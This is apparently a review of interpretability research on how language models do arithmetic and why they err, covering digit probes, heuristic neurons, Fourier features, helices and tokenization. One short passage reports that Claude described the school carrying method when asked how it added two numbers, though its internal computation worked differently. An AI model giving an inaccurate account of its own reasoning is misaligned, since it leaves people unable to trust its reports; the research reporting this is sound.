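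Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that compared noisy quantities should make many more errors on 121 and 122 than on 121 and 921. Llama was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the ones digit, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds.

A wrong carry can also change a single digit, so these errors alone don't show that Llama misreads digits. The size of the change could help separate the two explanations. The lookahead rule always chooses between two neighbouring digits, so it could turn 833 into 733 or 933 but never into 633. Counting the errors where the digit is off by more than one would show how many the rule can't explain.

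The single-digit errors also look different from those of the models that wrote 391 for 401, which is close in value but has two wrong digits. This may be because Llama writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it can't adjust the later digits to fit a wrong first digit.

### Digits on a circle

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside the models. They tried to read each digit as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock, so that 9 is next to 0. In base b, the digit t has the position

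(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

For each digit of a number, a trained probe maps the model's activations to a point on a circle, and the digit nearest that point is the probe's reading. The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. In base 10, they recovered every digit for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases they did so for less than 20%, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole number recovered less than 1%.

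The comparison between bases is the most convincing part of this experiment. The probes work much better in base 10 than in base 9 or 11, and there would be no obvious reason for this if the models stored a precise quantity and the probes computed the digits themselves. The result is more surprising for Llama, which reads any number up to 999 as one token rather than as separate digits.

To test whether Llama uses these representations, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit's representation to the opposite side of its circle, which changes the digit by 5. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325.

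The model gave exactly the intended answer 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the ones. It came close about half the time for each digit, for example by changing the correct digit to a value one away from the target. A random answer would be exactly right 0.1% of the time, so the circles clearly affect what the model writes. Coming close is less impressive for the hundreds digit, since nearly a fifth of random answers would be within 100 of the target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent numbers in some other way, or may have moved some of the information elsewhere before the layer they changed.

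These findings predict the form of the errors but not the model's answer to any given sum. A candidate procedure would also have to specify which digit will be wrong on which problems.

### Separate neurons for each column

The next question is whether the model also calculates each digit separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one column and ignore the others. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the ones column, so a neuron that responds to all three in the same way may help to calculate the last digit. They scored each neuron on how well its activity separated problems by the digits in one column, and grouped the high-scoring neurons by column.

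They then ran a model on one sum while replacing the activity of one group with its activity from another sum. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the ones group calculates only the last digit, using its activity from the second sum in the first should change 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of 200 addition problems for the ones group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. It worked less often in Llama 3 70B (24%, 15% and 33.5%).

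Separate groups of this kind would explain why so many of Llama's wrong answers have only one wrong digit, because a fault in one group would leave the other digits unaffected. But the separation isn't complete, since swapping the ones group in the smaller Llama also made answers with a changed tens digit noticeably more likely.

The researchers also tested whether the ones group also handles carries. They replaced its activity in 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity in 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the group handled the carry, the answer should become 582. The model's answer shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. Some other part of the network seems to handle carries, so the model could calculate each column correctly and still get a carry wrong, as the lookahead rule predicts.

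This experiment doesn't directly explain any errors. Except in the carry test, the problems had no carries, and the models solved at least 98.5% of such problems. A more direct test would take sums where a model gets one digit wrong and replace the activity of only that digit's group. If the answer became correct, the fault was probably in that group or its inputs. Some of the neurons behave like narrow rules, such as one that responds to results between 900 and 999. Separate column groups are therefore compatible with a heuristic ensemble.

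### The missing minus sign

A much simpler procedure, which finds the right number but omits its minus sign, predicts many errors in subtraction. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on problems with positive and negative answers. Most models were nearly perfect when the first number was larger and almost always wrong when it was smaller. The most common error the researchers identified was this missing minus sign.

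The candidate procedure is to subtract the smaller number from the larger, regardless of their order, and leave off the minus sign. It resembles the children's bug of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, but on 128 − 305, for example, that bug gives 223 and the candidate procedure gives 177.

Jobanputra and colleagues reported each model's accuracy on negative answers with and without counting the sign, so we can calculate the share of errors in which only the sign was missing. They tested the models with no worked examples in the prompt and with five.

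| Model | Correct, no examples | Correct if the sign is ignored, no examples | Errors explained, no examples | Errors explained, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 4% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 14% | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 34% | 28% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 49% | 49% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 25% | 24% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3% | 34% | 32% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 37% | 34% | 96% |
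| Qwen3 14B | 64% | 72% | 22% | 79% |

The OLMo models resemble a child with a stable bug as closely as any network in these studies. They fail most problems that require the missing step, and about 95% of their wrong answers are exactly what the bug predicts. The problems used numbers up to 999, so a wrong answer would rarely match the bug's by chance.

For the other six models, the missing sign explains between a fifth and a half of the errors when the prompt has no examples. The evidence is also weaker for Gemma and Qwen because their problems used only single digits, so a model that wrote a random digit from 1 to 9 would match the bug's answer about 11% of the time.

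With five examples, the models got the number right far more often, but most still left out the sign. Both Gemma models got every problem wrong, and in more than 90% of cases the sign was the only error. Perhaps the examples showed the models what kind of answer to write, which removed other errors and made the sign error easier to see. A researcher who tested the models only without examples might have missed how widespread the sign error was.

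The models had the same trouble with −b + a, where the minus sign is already in the question, so the order of the numbers isn't the cause. Jobanputra and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's last layer whether the answer should be negative, and the probes were more than 99% accurate in three models. They conclude that the models encode the sign but often fail to write it. That may be true, but the probes might have computed the sign themselves by comparing the two numbers.

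Instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which were further trained to follow requests, got 88% to 100% of the negative answers right. Jobanputra and colleagues found that OLMo 2's instruction-tuning data included subtraction problems with negative answers, and suggest that these removed the bug. A diagnosis of the original model would therefore be wrong for the version most people use.

### Testing for a rule without writing one down

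A researcher can also test for properties that any correct addition procedure should have, without specifying which procedure the model uses. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on sums of numbers up to 2^64. Yan, Lu and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the rules of addition should do no better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, should get A + B right whenever it gets B + A right, and should still be able to add if each digit is replaced by a new symbol.

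The models failed all three tests. For many of them, accuracy fell between four and six digits, rose between eight and ten, and then fell again. Neither a constant slip rate nor a bug in the column method would cause that rise, but the way a model splits long numbers into tokens might.

On the second test, with sampling off, Llama 3.1 8B got 13,324 of 50,000 pairs (27%) right in one order and wrong in the other. Yan and colleagues take such failures as evidence that the models match patterns instead of following rules, but a solver that follows the correct procedure with occasional slips would fail this test too. If it got 84% of sums right, and its errors on A + B and B + A were independent, it would get exactly one of the two right in 27% of pairs (2 × 0.84 × 0.16).

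The test is better at ruling out bugs. Each column has the same total whichever number comes first, so a bug in the column method should produce the same wrong answer in both orders. A model that often fails in only one order must be making many errors of another kind. With sampling on, the same Llama model failed all ten attempts on only six pairs.

In the third test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, such as Y for 7. No model got more than 7.5% of these sums right, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 99.8% right with ordinary digits. They conclude that the models haven't learned an abstract rule for addition. But a model could have a general procedure that works only on digits, such as one that uses the circular representations Levy and Geva found, and no quick way to convert Y to 7. A person who adds perfectly would also struggle to add in an unfamiliar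 code in their head.

Yan and colleagues also found that putting the rules of addition in the prompt lowered accuracy by 29%, whereas Raju and Netrapalli's prescribed method raised it for two of their three models. The two studies used different models and instructions, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. To find out why the symbols cause so many errors, a researcher could ask the model to translate them into digits before adding. If it then got the sums right, the errors would come from the translation rather than the addition.

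## The errors a collection of heuristics produces

A heuristic ensemble's mistakes depend on which of its narrow rules respond to a problem and how strongly those rules favour the right answer, so there is no faulty step for a researcher to find.

### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for rules of this kind in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token, so a model had to produce its whole answer at once.

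Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of the network that solve the problem. They replaced one part's activity with its activity from another problem, as Baeumel and colleagues did with groups of neurons, and measured how much the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. The parts that mattered were a few attention heads, which copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the problem, and the layers of neurons in the second half of the network, which turn this information into an answer. When they replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance by their measure.

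They then repeated the swap for individual neurons. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to give the right answers. That makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations.

Nikankin and colleagues then worked out what these neurons respond to. One is most active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, when the answer has a 6 in the tens place, or when the two numbers are equal. The researchers wrote down a large set of such rules and counted a neuron as matching a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems the neuron contributed to most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

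That figure is unlikely to be due to chance, because if a rule covers a tenth of all problems, a neuron with random activity would overlap with it by about 10%, far below 60%. But the matching can make a neuron look more like a separate rule than it is. For example, if a neuron's activity rises and falls smoothly with the last digit of the answer and peaks at 8, the tenth of problems on which it is most active will be those with answers ending in 8. It will match the rule "the answer ends in 8" perfectly, although it also responds to 7 and 9.

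To test each rule, Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron that matched it, then gave the model 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't, all of which the model had previously solved. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on the others. In another test, for each problem, they switched off the neurons for all the rules that cover it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that don't cover it. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at early checkpoints.

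"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" and no robust algorithm. The tests show that the neurons matter on the problems their labels predict. They are weaker evidence that no algorithm connects the neurons, because switching off the part of a column-by-column procedure that computes last digits would also cause errors on the problems that depend on it.

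### Fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones

Nikankin and colleagues considered two possible reasons why such a network fails. The first is that too few rules might cover a problem. For example, a neuron might respond to most problems with an even first number but not to 226 − 68. The second is that enough rules might cover the problem but give the right answer too little support.

They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the idea that errors come from having too few matching neurons. The matching neurons gave the right answer slightly more total support on the solved problems, which fits the idea that errors come from too little support for the right answer.

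This is very little evidence. With 50 problems in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of 0.4 standard deviations between the averages, and Nikankin and colleagues call the gap slight. Llama 3 8B also got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications, so its errors may have different causes in different operations, and 50 errors spread over four operations would leave about a dozen for each.

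The comparison also covers only support for the right answer. A network that gives a wrong answer has usually given the right one too little support, whatever the reason, so a network with a bug would show the same gap. To tell a bug from a collection of heuristics, the researcher has to look at which wrong answer the network gave.

### What a vote predicts

A small example shows which wrong answers to expect. Suppose four rules vote on 226 − 68 = 158:

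- Answers from 150 to 180 get two votes.
- Answers from 130 to 160 get two votes.
- Answers ending in 8 get two votes.
- Even answers get one vote.

The right answer gets seven votes and no other answer gets more than five. The table shows what happens when some of the rules fail to respond.

| Rules that fail | Answers tied for the most votes |
|---|---|
| None | 158 |
| Even answers | 158 |
| Answers ending in 8 | 150, 152, 154, 156, 158, 160 |
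| 150 to 180 | 138, 148, 158 |
| 130 to 160 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Both ranges | Every number ending in 8 |

A weak last-digit vote produces errors that are close to the right answer but have the wrong last digit. A weak range vote produces errors that are off by a multiple of 10, so the last digit is still right. Some rules can fail without changing the answer, because the others are enough to determine it. In a real network, thousands of neurons vote with different strengths, so small differences in strength will decide which of the tied answers wins.

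A pupil who adds ten to the ones column but takes nothing from the tens would also get 168, one of these errors. But that bug only affects problems that need a borrow and always makes the answer too large, whereas a weak range vote can make the answer too large or too small, even when no borrow is needed.

### Removing one kind of vote

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, deliberately produced both kinds of error. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right, then looked at how each layer changed the scores of the possible answers.

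The scores rose and fell in regular waves. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave with a period of 2 raises the score of every even number, and a wave with a period of 10 raises 98, 108 and 118 equally. Waves with very long periods raise a broad band of numbers around 108. The long waves give a rough range, and the short ones pick out one number within it. Zhou and colleagues call these waves Fourier features, after the mathematics that splits a pattern into waves.

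They removed the long or short waves from the attention layers or the neuron layers and tested the model again.

| Waves removed | Accuracy | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | |
| Long waves from the neuron layers | 35.9% | Off by 10, 50 or 100, with the right last digit |
| Short waves from the attention layers | 78.4% | Off by less than 6 |
| Long waves from the attention layers | 99.1% | |
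| Short waves from the neuron layers | 98.1% | |

The voting example predicts these errors, which come from different parts of the network. The experiment shows that a known fault leaves a recognisable pattern of errors, but not that the model's ordinary errors come from the same faults, since damage on this scale never happens in normal use.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same design on the same sums without first training it on general text. This network got only 94.4% of the sums right, had no short waves, and was often wrong by one. A network that can only estimate the size of an answer should make small errors like these.

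Models trained on general text usually make the opposite kind of error. On the same range of sums, with four worked examples in the prompt, the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model), 87% for Google's PaLM 2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Random errors would be multiples of 10 about 10% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that these closed models also use Fourier features, but the errors are weak evidence for that. A missed carry from the ones column or a fault that affects only the tens digit, as in Llama's single-digit errors, can also make a sum wrong by 10. Sums this small are easy for GPT-4, so its 100% figure may come from a handful of mistakes.

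### Two paths in Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division of labour in the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, one path estimates the total as about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95.

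Claude would still get the sum right if the estimate were off by almost 5, because any number between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5. If the estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be too small by 10. Two such paths would therefore produce errors that are multiples of 10, as long as the last-digit path is the more reliable one.

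When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add in some other way. A model's account of how it got an answer is therefore poor evidence of the procedure it used, even if the account describes a correct way to add.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found features for the ones and tens digits of a sum in single neurons of another model, and credits Nikankin and colleagues with finding them earlier. So some of the paths Anthropic describes may be what Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics.

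### An impossible remainder

The last digit of a sum is easy to work out because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The last digit of a remainder is harder to find. To find 1025 mod 57, the remainder when 1025 is divided by 57, a solver has to subtract 57 as many times as it will go. It goes 17 times, which makes 969 and leaves 56. The last digit of the remainder depends on that 17, so a solver can't find it from the last digits of 1025 and 57 alone.

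In an informal test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered this question without writing out any working, and gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. Both are impossible, because a remainder after division by 57 can't be more than 56. But both are close to the right answer, as one would expect from a network that can estimate size well but has no way to get the exact last digit. Across 56 questions, from 970 mod 57 to 1025 mod 57, its most likely answer was usually within 3 of the right one.

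The model's errors look more like a poor estimate than a wrong multiplication, because they grow with the number. Wrongly taking 17 × 57 to be 966 would exactly explain both errors. The model would then answer 59 for 1025 and 52 for 1018, where the right remainder is 49, and 52 was its most likely answer for 1018, at 60%. But the same mistake would make every answer in the range too large by 3, and the model did much better on the lower numbers.

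Gemma 2 2B made a similar mistake on 15 mod 7, where its most likely answer was 8 and the correct answer, 1, came second. The model might have estimated the remainder too high, or it might have subtracted 7 once and stopped. Testing it on 22 mod 7 could help distinguish these explanations, because a solver that subtracts only once would answer 15, which is far from any reasonable estimate of a remainder.

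### The middle digits of a product

The first and last digits of a product are easy to find. The last digit of 27 × 38 is 6, because 7 × 8 = 56 and the other digits can't change it. The leading digits give the approximate size, which nearly determines the first digit of the answer. A middle digit depends on several products and on the carries between them.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on multiplications of three to five digits, with spaces between the digits to make each a separate token. Both models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time. On the longer problems, accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing, so accuracy plotted by digit position is U-shaped.

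Deng and colleagues explain the U-shaped accuracy curve by how many input digits are needed to get each digit of the answer. For each answer digit, they set some of the input digits to zero and checked how often the remaining ones still gave the right result. When few input digits remained, the result was right much more often at the ends of the answer than in the middle. They conclude that models first learn shortcuts that use few digits and add more complicated ones only when training requires them.

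The explanation fits the last digit very well but the first digit less well. In 93 × 47, the leading digits give 90 × 40 = 3600, but the right answer is 4371. A solver that used only the leading digits would often get the first digit wrong, so a model that is right more than 95% of the time must be using more than those.

Slips in the school method could also produce a dip, since the middle columns involve the most work. In a five-digit multiplication, the rightmost column needs one product and the fifth from the right needs five. But a solver that slips on 5% of products will get all 15 products in the five rightmost columns right 46% of the time. Slips in the additions would lower this, but a drop from 95% at one end to 10% in the middle is hard to explain unless adding is much less reliable than multiplying.

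A bug is harder to rule out, because Deng and colleagues scored only whether each digit was right. A network that always dropped a particular carry would get middle digits wrong in a consistent way, while a network without a usable rule should make scattered errors. Comparing the wrong digits with the right ones would show which kind of error the network made.

### A clock instead of a vote

The strongest evidence for a more unified method comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a by its size and by its position on several circles, given by

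cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Because the number also moves along a line as it goes round the circles, they call this shape a helix.

Such a network can add the way one works out times on a clock. For 15 + 93, it starts at 5 on the ten-position dial and moves forward 3 to reach 8. On the 100-position dial, it starts at 15 and moves forward 93, which also ends at 8. The size along the line shows that the answer is 108 rather than 8. The same steps work for every pair of numbers, so this would be a general algorithm.

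In GPT-J, the attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the problem. Neurons in the middle layers then build the helix for the sum, and neurons in the later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal representation of a number with the nine values that describe the number's position on the helix. This restored most of the effect of the original representation (7.21 on their scale, compared with 8.34) and more than a general-purpose nine-value summary did (6.13), so the model clearly uses something very like the helix.

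Kantamneni and Tegmark also used GPT-J's errors to look for a fault. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were too small by 10 and 27.9% were too large by 10. A missed carry would explain answers that are too small by 10, but only in sums where the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Such sums were no more common among these errors than among the others. This result is convincing because if missed carries had caused all these errors, every one would have come from a sum with a carry, compared with 45% of sums in general.

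The waves provide a better explanation. Suppose each wave has the same strength and peaks at the right answer. The table then shows how much score a wrong answer loses on each wave.

| Wrong by | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
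| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An answer that is off by 10 scores only slightly lower than the correct one, so a small disturbance can give it the highest score. GPT-J also tends to give smaller numbers higher scores, which would explain why its answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the exact calculation that combines the two helices into one. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, and they accept that the clock could be one method in an ensemble. They told GPT-J to output only a number, and it got 80.5% of sums right. Nikankin and colleagues gave it no instruction and used numbers up to 300, and it got 23% of additions right. GPT-J may have worked somewhat differently in the two studies.

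The two accounts overlap more than their names suggest. A neuron that reads the ten-position dial would count as a rule about last digits in Nikankin and colleagues' classification. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the clock and the findings of Nikankin and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Anthropic as examples of one strategy of working with several remainders at once. Baeumel and colleagues found another kind of organization, with separate groups of neurons for each digit. These groups include almost two-thirds of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, the main model in Nikankin and colleagues' study.

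Errors of 10 fit both a clock and a vote, so they can't show which one GPT-J uses, but other errors might. The last stage of a clock uses only the sum. If GPT-J gets 37 + 48 wrong because of a fault in that stage, it should have the same trouble with 36 + 49 and 22 + 63, which also make 85. An ensemble with many rules about particular ranges of the two numbers, such as "both are in the thirties", could fail on one of these and solve the others. A researcher could group the 10,000 addition problems by total and check whether the errors cluster by total or by pair.

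### Rule-like errors without rules

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1980s over whether a network with no rules could make the same errors as children learning the past tense. Young children often say "came" correctly, then start saying "comed", and later return to "came". Many researchers took "comed" as proof that the child had learned the rule of adding "-ed" and was applying it too widely.

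Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained a simple network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. The network contained no rule about "-ed", only connections that grew stronger or weaker with each example. They trained it first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network got the irregular verbs right at first, then produced errors like "comed", and gradually recovered. Since a network can make these errors without a rule, "comed" doesn't prove that a child or a machine has learned one.

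Pinker and Prince (1988) replied in *On Language and Connectionism* that the errors had come from the training schedule. The network began to produce "comed" when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added a large number of regular verbs to its training, and children experience no such sudden increase. Pinker and Prince also examined the network's other mistakes, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail" and "squakt" for "squat", which someone who knows the "-ed" rule would be very unlikely to make.

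A researcher who collected only errors like "comed" would have concluded that the network had learned a rule. Testing unfamiliar verbs as well would have turned up "membled", an error that adding "-ed" doesn't explain. This is one reason a diagnosis of a network should meet Brown and VanLehn's standard of explaining a whole test.

McClelland returned to the question in 1989 with a task that the psychologist Robert Siegler had used to diagnose children's rules. The child sees a balance scale with weights at various distances from the centre and says which side will go down. In the sequence of rules Siegler described, the youngest children compare only the weights. Later they also compare the distances, but only if the weights are equal. The most advanced rule multiplies each weight by its distance. Siegler credited a child with a rule if the rule predicted at least 20 of the child's 24 answers.

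McClelland trained a small network on such problems, with extra examples in which only the weights differed. The network had no rules, and its connections changed gradually, yet its answers passed through periods that matched Siegler's rules, much as children's do. A network can meet the standard of 20 out of 24 answers matching a rule while weighing evidence in a way that the rule doesn't describe.

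Problems of the same type can distinguish a child who follows a rule from a network that adds up evidence, if the gap between the two sides' products varies. Suppose one side has three weights at distance 2 and the other has two weights at distance 4, so the products are 6 and 8. Moving the three weights to distance 1 changes the products to 3 and 8. A child who compares only the weights gets both problems wrong. A network that adds up evidence from weight and distance is more likely to get the second one right, because the gap is larger. Ferretti and Butterfield (1986) found that the rules children appeared to use also depended partly on the size of this gap, so Siegler's rules may have been too simple a description of the children as well.

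## How number tokens distort the diagnosis

The candidate procedures for written arithmetic work on columns of digits, but a language model receives tokens. One token may hold a single digit, three digits or an irregular piece of a number, depending on the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. A fault that follows the token boundaries can look like a carrying mistake. The same carrying mistake can produce different errors in two models whose tokenizers split numbers differently.

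### One sum, cut three ways

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how tokenizers have treated numbers. Early tokenizers made tokens from strings that were common in a body of text, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. Mistral and the first two generations of Llama give each digit its own token. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Llama 3 and OpenAI's more recent open models also have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits, while Qwen models give each digit its own token.

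The table shows one of Singh and Strouse's sums, with a space between tokens. The last column groups the digits the way commas do.

| | One digit per token | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

When each token holds one digit, a column is a pair of tokens, much as on paper. Tokens can also hold three digits each, grouped from the right. In 8302080 + 3529456, each pair of these tokens adds up to one token of the answer, with 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11.

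Grouping digits in threes from the left is awkward here because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added. The first pair of tokens gives 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the next pair (208 + 945 = 1153) makes it 1183. The answer's first token, 118, holds only three of those four digits, so the final 3 starts the next token, 315, whose other two digits come from 1153. The last token, 36, also combines digits from two different sums.

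On paper, this problem has three carries, out of the tens, the thousands and the millions. A model that reads single digits has to pass each carry from one token to another. If tokens group the digits in threes from the right, all three carries stay within a group. If they group the digits in threes from the left, the carry out of the thousands crosses between groups, and the carry out of the millions adds a digit to the answer, which shifts its groups.

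Number tokens also change which carries are hard to predict. The lookahead rule has to guess whenever the next column's digits add up to 9, about one time in ten. A solver that adds whole groups and looks one group ahead has to guess only when the next group adds up to 999, one time in a thousand.

Whether an error is "off by one" also depends on how the number is split into tokens. Suppose a model answers 11931536 instead of 11831536. With single-digit tokens, it has written 9 for 8, and with digits grouped in threes from the left, it has written 119 for 118. Both tokens are off by one. With digits grouped in threes from the right, it has written 931 for 831, which is off by 100. Similarly, a model that misaligns a number by one token shifts it by one decimal place with single-digit tokens, but usually by three places with three-digit groups.

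### Errors at fixed positions

Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 random sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits, so that each number took up three tokens. The prompt contained up to eight worked examples, and sampling was off. They couldn't change the closed models' tokenizer, so they wrote the numbers with commas to make the digit groups start from the right. With eight examples, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

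Singh and Strouse tried a space, a full stop, a dollar sign and a hash sign in the same places as the commas, and these worked about as well. The benefit therefore probably did not depend on something particular to commas, such as how common they are in ordinary text. The extra tokens also gave the model more steps in which to compute, but this doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs did not close the gap, and separators that grouped the digits from the left often made GPT-3.5 worse.

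A further experiment tested GPT-3.5 on 1,300 sums, 100 for each possible combination of lengths. When the answer was as long as one of the two numbers, it made little difference whether digits were grouped from the left or the right. When the answer was a digit longer than both, accuracy fell to 8.25% with digits grouped in threes from the left. In 91.25% of these 400 sums, the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect on accuracy.

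Singh and Strouse argue that such a regular pattern suggests an underlying algorithm rather than a loose match to similar sums seen in training. The pattern shows where the error falls, but it doesn't predict the model's answers, because the wrong fourth digits were spread fairly evenly, with off-by-one errors slightly more common.

One candidate procedure adds each pair of matching input groups and writes the sum as a group of the answer. On the example above, it would write 153 as the second token instead of 315, and so would usually get the fifth and sixth digits wrong too. GPT-3.5 got those digits wrong only some of the time. It seems to have placed the digits from the second pair of tokens correctly but failed to recover the last digit of the first pair's sum. No one has written down a procedure that predicts which digit the model writes in its place.

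Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one, including 24 of 25 when digits were grouped in threes from the right and 53 of 56 when they were grouped in threes from the left. Of those 77 errors, 75 were in the last digit of a token, where a carry arrives from the next group. If GPT-3.5 had been adding column by column, its errors should have been spread over all three digits.

Yet GPT-3.5's carries between groups were less reliable than they would be if it checked the whole next group, though more reliable than if it checked only the next column. When digits are grouped in threes from the right, each sum has two places where a carry can pass between groups. A solver that checked the whole next group and guessed only when it had to would get about 0.1% of sums wrong, and one that checked only the next column would get about 10% wrong. GPT-3.5 got 1.8% wrong.

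GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the problem came with commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The effect of digit grouping was just as strong in newer versions of GPT-3.5, weaker in GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Changing the tokenizer and little else

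Singh and Strouse wrote that the ideal experiment would train the same model on the same data with different tokenizers. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports an approximation of this with models of about 1.45 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of web text, mathematics and code. The table shows their average accuracy on arithmetic problems when the prompt includes five worked examples.

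| Digits | Irregular tokens | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Single-digit tokens were clearly best for numbers with three or more digits, though all the models did poorly at those lengths. A tokenizer with more tokens needs more parameters to represent them, so the researchers gave those models fewer layers to keep the total size equal. The models therefore differed in depth as well as in tokenizer. The researchers reported only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the models made different kinds of errors.

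Another experiment in the same article is more useful for diagnosis. The researchers took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had learned with digits grouped in threes from the left, and switched its tokenizer to group them from the right, without retraining. Its average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%. In sums whose answer needed an extra token, grouping from the left was slightly better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, and grouping from the right was better at other lengths. Since the model's parameters were identical in both conditions, any error that disappeared must have depended on the grouping.

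In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied the tokens a model reads independently of the tokens it writes. They trained small networks on three-digit sums in four versions, with numbers written as either one token or three in the question and in the answer. They put the ones digit first so that a network could work out each digit without anticipating a carry.

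They report that the speed and reliability of learning depended on the answer's tokens and hardly at all on the question's. Accuracy in the best runs fits this pattern less well. Networks that read digits and wrote whole numbers got 98.9% of sums right, about the same as the 98.6% for networks that read whole numbers and wrote digits. Only networks that both read and wrote whole numbers did worse, at 85.3%.

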